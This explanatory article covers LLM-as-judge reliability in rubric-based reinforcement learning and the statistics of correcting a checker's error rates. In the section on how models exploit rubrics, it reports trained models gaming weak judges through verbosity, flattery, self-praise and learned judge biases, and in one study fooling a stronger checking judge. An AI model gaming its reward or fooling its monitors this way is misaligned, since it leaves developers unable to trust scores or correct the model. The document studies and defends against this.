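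Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best judge for research reports, with a balanced accuracy of 94.7%. Balanced accuracy is the average of a judge's accuracy on met criteria and its accuracy on unmet criteria. GPT-5.4 was the best judge for coding, with 89.4%, equivalent to a *J* of about 0.79. Individual human annotators scored 94.5% and 90.5% against the final labels, so the best judges were about as reliable as a person. Other models were much worse, such as Qwen3.5 9B, which scored 71.6% on coding.

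Accurate judging can take many model calls. When researchers asked about four or five criteria in one call, every judge they tested became less accurate on coding sessions, often by more than 10 points. Majority voting helped, but most of the gain came from the first three to five votes. Judging eight responses to a single training question on ten criteria, with each criterion judged separately and three votes per criterion, would take 240 calls.

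### How models exploit rubrics

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 7B on medical and science questions with either a weak or a strong judge. Every 25 steps, three leading models checked the criteria that the training judge had newly credited. The table shows the share of these criteria, by weight, that all three models rejected.

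| Subject | Weak judge (GPT-4o mini) | Strong judge (GPT-OSS-120B) |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% | 15% to 21%, with no upward trend |
| Science | Rose from 63% to 75% | 19% to 28%, with no upward trend |

With the weak judge, the reward kept rising after the responses had stopped improving. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the model peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the strong judge, it was still improving at the end of training.

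The judges' errors fell into three groups of similar size. The judges accepted responses that met only part of a requirement, credited claims that the response never stated, or accepted something on the same topic in place of the specific point required. The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but they were split among the three groups in nearly the same proportions.

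A better judge cannot fix a rubric that rewards the wrong things. In the medical experiment with the strong judge, the three leading models chose the trained model's responses on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but chose the original model's on 78.4% of prompts without it. On a 7-point scale, training had improved completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

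The likely reason is that 90.2% of the rubric weight was for including something in the response, and only 8.6% was for accurate claims or the absence of unwanted content. A model can meet more of the inclusion criteria by writing more, and the trained model's responses became longer and contained more false claims. Mahmoud and colleagues did not test whether a different balance would prevent this. The judges without a rubric were also language models and may have penalised length too heavily, so doctors' ratings would be stronger evidence.

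Other tricks exploit the judge's preferences. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists flattery, self-praise and verbosity among the behaviors that rubric training can produce. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which researchers planted eight biases in judges, and models learned to exploit six of them after 68 to 478 training steps.

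A stronger judge can help reveal exploitation here too. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses one from another model family to score the same responses every 20 steps, and checks whether the gap between the two judges' scores grows. The size of the gap means little by itself, because one judge may be stricter. But Gupta and Joshi report one study in which models trained with reasoning judges learned to fool the stronger judge as well.

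### When pass or fail is the better choice

A pass or fail verdict is usually better when a task has one clear requirement and a reliable way to check it. If someone needs a timetable without clashes, a short program can check every entry, and a graded judge would only add errors. Gupta and Joshi also think it is reasonable to choose rule-based rewards because they are harder to exploit. A graded score is most useful on questions where nearly all responses get the same verdict.

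Pass or fail also suits requirements that a response must meet no matter how well it does on everything else. On a rubric with ten equally weighted criteria, a coding agent that deletes a user's files but meets the other nine criteria would score 0.9. Such requirements should be separate checks that a response has to pass before it can earn any credit on the rubric.

Even within a rubric, it often makes sense to judge each criterion as met or unmet. Peng and colleagues chose yes or no questions because a graded scale needs a definition for every level and leaves more to the annotators' taste. Two independent groups of people answering these questions agreed on 90.4% of the labels.

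## Measuring a checker's errors and correcting the score

A developer who knows how often a checker errs can calculate the model's true accuracy from the observed score. Estimating the error rates on real responses requires some human labelling, which Xin's audit with rewritten reference answers did not need.

### Estimating both error rates

Suppose a model has given 10,000 responses, and the checker accepted 6,400 and rejected 3,600. The developer draws 200 at random from each group, shuffles them together and has people label each one as correct or wrong. The labellers should not see the checker's verdicts, which could sway them in doubtful cases. They find 2 wrong responses among the 200 accepted and 39 correct responses among the 200 rejected.

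The developer then scales each sample up to the size of its group:

| | Correct | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 6,336 | 64 | 6,400 |
| Rejected | 702 | 2,898 | 3,600 |

The false rejection rate *r* is 702 / 7,038, or 10.0%, and the false acceptance rate *a* is 64 / 2,962, or 2.2%. The model's true accuracy is about 70.4%, while its score from the checker was 64%. Without the scaling, *r* would be 16.5% (39 of 237), because rejected responses make up half of the sample but only 36% of the full set.

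These estimates come from small samples. The 95% interval for the share of correct responses among the rejected ones is 14.6% to 25.5%, which puts *r* between about 8% and 13%. The interval for *a* is about 0.6% to 7%, which is very wide for such a small rate, because the sample contained only two false acceptances. The accuracy estimate has a margin of about ±2.2 points. Labelling 400 random responses and ignoring the checker would give a margin of ±4.5 points, so the checker's verdicts make the estimate more precise even though some are wrong.

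Labelling mistakes most distort the estimated rate of the rarer error. If people wrongly failed 1% of the correct responses that the checker had accepted, the estimate of *a* would almost double. It makes sense to have a second person review every apparent false acceptance, mixed with some other responses so that the reviewer can't guess the first label.

### Why accepted responses are not enough

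Labelling only the accepted responses would show that 99% of them are correct, but it would miss all 702 false rejections. Because every labelled response passed the check, *r* would appear to be 0% and *a* 100%, whatever their true values.

Medical researchers call this problem verification bias. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives the example of the PSA blood test for prostate cancer. Doctors usually recommend a biopsy only if the PSA level is above a threshold, so they have little information about cancer in men with lower levels.

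*Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* explains the usual correction, by Begg and Greenes. It takes the share of patients with the disease among those who had the definitive test and applies it to untested patients with the same screening result. The scaling in the table works the same way. It requires labels for both accepted and rejected responses, and it becomes unreliable when the sample contains few false negatives, which correspond to a checker's false rejections. A developer whose checker rarely rejects correct answers therefore needs to label many rejected responses.

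### Correcting a score

In the example, the true accuracy follows directly from the table. To correct the score of a new set of responses without labelling it, the developer can solve the observed-score formula for *p*:

p = (s − a) / J

If the observed score *s* is 64%, *a* is 2% and *r* is 10%, then *J* is 0.88 and *p* is 0.62 / 0.88, or about 70.5%. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Lee and colleagues apply it to judges and give its approximate variance:

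variance = [s(1 − s)/n + (1 − p)² · a(1 − a)/m₀ + p² · r(1 − r)/m₁] / J²

Here *n* is the number of scored responses, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the numbers of responses that humans labeled wrong and correct. With 1,000 scored responses and 100 labels of each kind, the corrected score is 70.5% with a margin of 5.9 points. The raw score has a smaller margin of 3.0 points, but its interval of 61% to 67% does not contain the true value.

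Scoring an unlimited number of responses would reduce the margin only to 4.8 points, because the error rates would still be uncertain. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from *r*. Lee and colleagues' rule for dividing the labels would assign about 160 of the 200 to correct responses and 40 to wrong ones, which would reduce the margin to 4.0 points.

Sometimes it is better to ignore the judge and calculate accuracy from the labels alone. Lee and colleagues' analysis implies that, if the two error rates are equal, the corrected score can be more precise than one calculated from the labels alone only when *J* is above about 0.71. None of the seven judges they tested on human preference votes from Chatbot Arena was good enough, but GPT-4.1 mini was good enough on another benchmark.

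Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, recommend methods that combine the labels and the verdicts more efficiently. One of them, PPI++, starts from the accuracy in a random labelled sample and adjusts it:

p = labelled accuracy + λ × (pass rate of unlabelled responses − pass rate of labelled responses)

Suppose 71% of the labelled responses are correct, and the checker passes 65% of the labelled responses but 64% of the unlabelled ones. The labelled sample was probably slightly too easy, so the method lowers the 71% estimate by the one-point difference in pass rates multiplied by a weight, λ. If λ is 0.8, the estimate drops to 70.2%. The method sets λ to minimise the estimate's variance, so a useless checker gets a λ near zero and the estimate relies on the labels.

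PPI++ requires labelled responses of the same kind as those being scored. Lee and colleagues found that related methods gave biased results when the labelled set was easier or harder than the test set, while the Rogan–Gladen formula did not. PPI++ is therefore better with fresh labels, but the formula is better with old ones if the checker's error rates have not changed.

### When the correction fails

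The formula divides by *J*, so a poor checker, which has a small *J*, magnifies any error in the estimates. If *J* is 0.1, a one-point error in the observed score changes the corrected score by 10 points. If *J* is zero, the observed score equals *a* regardless of the model's accuracy, so no correction is possible.

The error rates can also differ between models. Suppose a developer measures *a* = 2% and *r* = 10% on one model, then uses these rates to correct another model's score. The second model is right 70% of the time, but the checker rejects 20% of its correct answers because of their formatting. Its observed score is 56.6%, and the formula corrects it to only 62%.

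In Fiedler's biology test, Gemma scored lower than Qwen despite being 4.8 points more accurate. The table gives the estimates with Mistral Large as the judge.

| Method | Estimated lead of Gemma (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Formula, same error rates for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Formula, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
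| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Using the same error rates for both models made the mistake much worse. Using separate rates for each model gave an interval too wide to be useful, because the judge's *J* for Gemma was only 0.09. PPI++ ranked the two models correctly but overestimated the gap between them.

On maths questions, the judge's *J* was higher and did not differ clearly between the models. Correcting the models' scores with shared error rates still turned a true lead of 0.3 points into a deficit of 8.9. Fiedler recommends measuring *J* separately for each model and making weaker claims when it is low or differs between models.

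### Noise from other sources

Even with a perfect checker, a model's score depends on the choice of questions, the random seed (the number that determines which tokens the model happens to pick), the decoding settings and the hardware. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) measured several of these effects on nine small reasoning models in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*. On AIME 2024, which has only 30 questions, changing the seed moved scores by up to 15 points. Changing the temperature also moved scores by up to 15 points.

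The same model's score differed by up to 8 points across five computing clusters, even after averaging over several seeds. Some of that difference may still be random variation between seeds. If scores have a standard deviation of 5 points across seeds, the average of ten runs still has a standard error of 1.6 points.

Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend running small benchmarks with at least ten seeds, on standard hardware and software. When they retested models this way, many published improvements disappeared. The OpenRS paper reported gains of 10 to 15 points from reinforcement learning, but in the retest its three versions scored 28.9% to 31.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 28.7% for the model they started from. DeepScaleR, which started from the same model, improved to 37.0%.

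Setting the temperature to zero removes the randomness of sampling but not the effects of rounding. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) ran models at temperature zero with 12 combinations of graphics chips and batch sizes. With BF16, a common 16-bit number format, a 7B reasoning model's accuracy on AIME 2024 had a standard deviation of up to 9 points across these combinations. With 32-bit numbers, its accuracy hardly varied.

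More seeds cannot compensate for having too few questions. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the two sources of noise. For *N* questions with *K* responses each, the variance of the score is:

(variance between questions + variance between responses / K) / N

More responses per question reduce only the second term. Wang found that this term is usually the larger one when two models are compared question by question. On HumanEval, a set of 164 coding problems, two models' scores typically need to be 11 points apart for the difference to be significant if each model answers each problem once and the analysis treats the scores as unrelated. Comparing the models question by question and averaging over many responses reduces the required gap to 2 to 4 points.

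None of this removes a checker's systematic errors, such as a judge's tendency to favour certain models. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, estimated this effect from 350,000 judgments on a scale from 0 to 5. With one judge and 30 questions, the smallest reliably detectable difference was 0.58 to 1.24 points, depending on the benchmark. The median of 60 published improvements was 0.28.

Repeated runs can also hide a judge's random errors if they return stored copies of earlier responses. In Anand's first attempt, 99.8% of the repeated calls did this, which made the judges look perfectly consistent.

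### What to report

Fewer than a quarter of the 628 papers Anand reviewed stated whether the researchers ran their evaluation more than once. Gupta and Joshi propose the following list for studies that use a checker in training. The last column gives the purpose of each group of items.

| Topic | What to report | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Checker | Name, version, extraction settings and coverage; how much it judges in one call; its output limit; the grader used for final scores | Scores that depend on hidden settings; crashes or cut-off verdicts that count as rejections |
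| Checker errors | *a* and *r*, or *J* with an interval, on the model's own responses at the start and end of training; whether errors are random or follow a pattern; tests with deceptive answers; share of invalid responses | Outdated error rates; errors that a model can learn to exploit |
| Training | A trusted measure of performance next to the reward; final and best checkpoints; pass@*k* as well as single-attempt accuracy; several seeds or the variance | Rising rewards without real improvement; a collapse after the best checkpoint; lucky runs |
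| Evaluation | Several model families; comparison runs with random rewards and with rewards for format alone; benchmarks newer than the model and a test for memorised questions; results by problem and category | Gains that do not depend on correct verdicts; memorised answers; losses hidden by an average |
| Rewards without reference answers | Accuracy of the rewards, not only of the answers used in place of a reference | Rewards that become less accurate during training |
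| Data and release | Checked reference answers; example solutions selected by true performance; published verdicts and code | Wrong references; tampering learned from examples; results that others cannot recheck |

Using several model families is necessary because 44 of the 46 training studies in Gupta and Joshi's review used a Qwen model. Results for each problem can reveal losses that don't show in the average. In one study from the review, single-attempt accuracy stayed level or rose even though the models lost the ability to solve 21.6% of the problems and gained the ability to solve only 0.7%.

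Some methods compute rewards without reference answers by treating the model's most common answer as correct. In one experiment, only 37% of these majority answers were right at the start of training, but 92% of the rewards were, because wrong responses rarely matched a wrong majority answer and so were still marked wrong. In another, reward accuracy fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 steps while the average reward kept rising.

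The list leaves out temperature and hardware, though Hochlehnert and colleagues' results suggest including them. It also omits whether a score is raw or corrected and whether the error rates come from the same model, both of which Fiedler's own checklist covers.

### Measuring again after training

Gupta and Joshi ask for the checker's error rates at the start and end of training because the model's responses change, and the error rates may change with them. They note that evidence of such changes in error rates is still limited for checkers that use a reference answer. But a developer cannot assume that the initial rates still hold, since training rewards whatever the checker accepts, including wrong answers.

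Suppose a model's true accuracy is 50% before and after training. Before training, *a* is 2% and *r* is 10%, so the observed score is 46%. During training, the model learns the format the checker expects, which lowers *r* to 2%. It also learns a way to get some wrong answers accepted, which raises *a* to 10%. *J* is still 0.88, but the observed score rises to 54%.

Correcting the new score with the old error rates gives 59%, which is further from the truth than the raw score. The developer has to label new samples of both accepted and rejected responses to find out that the model has not improved.
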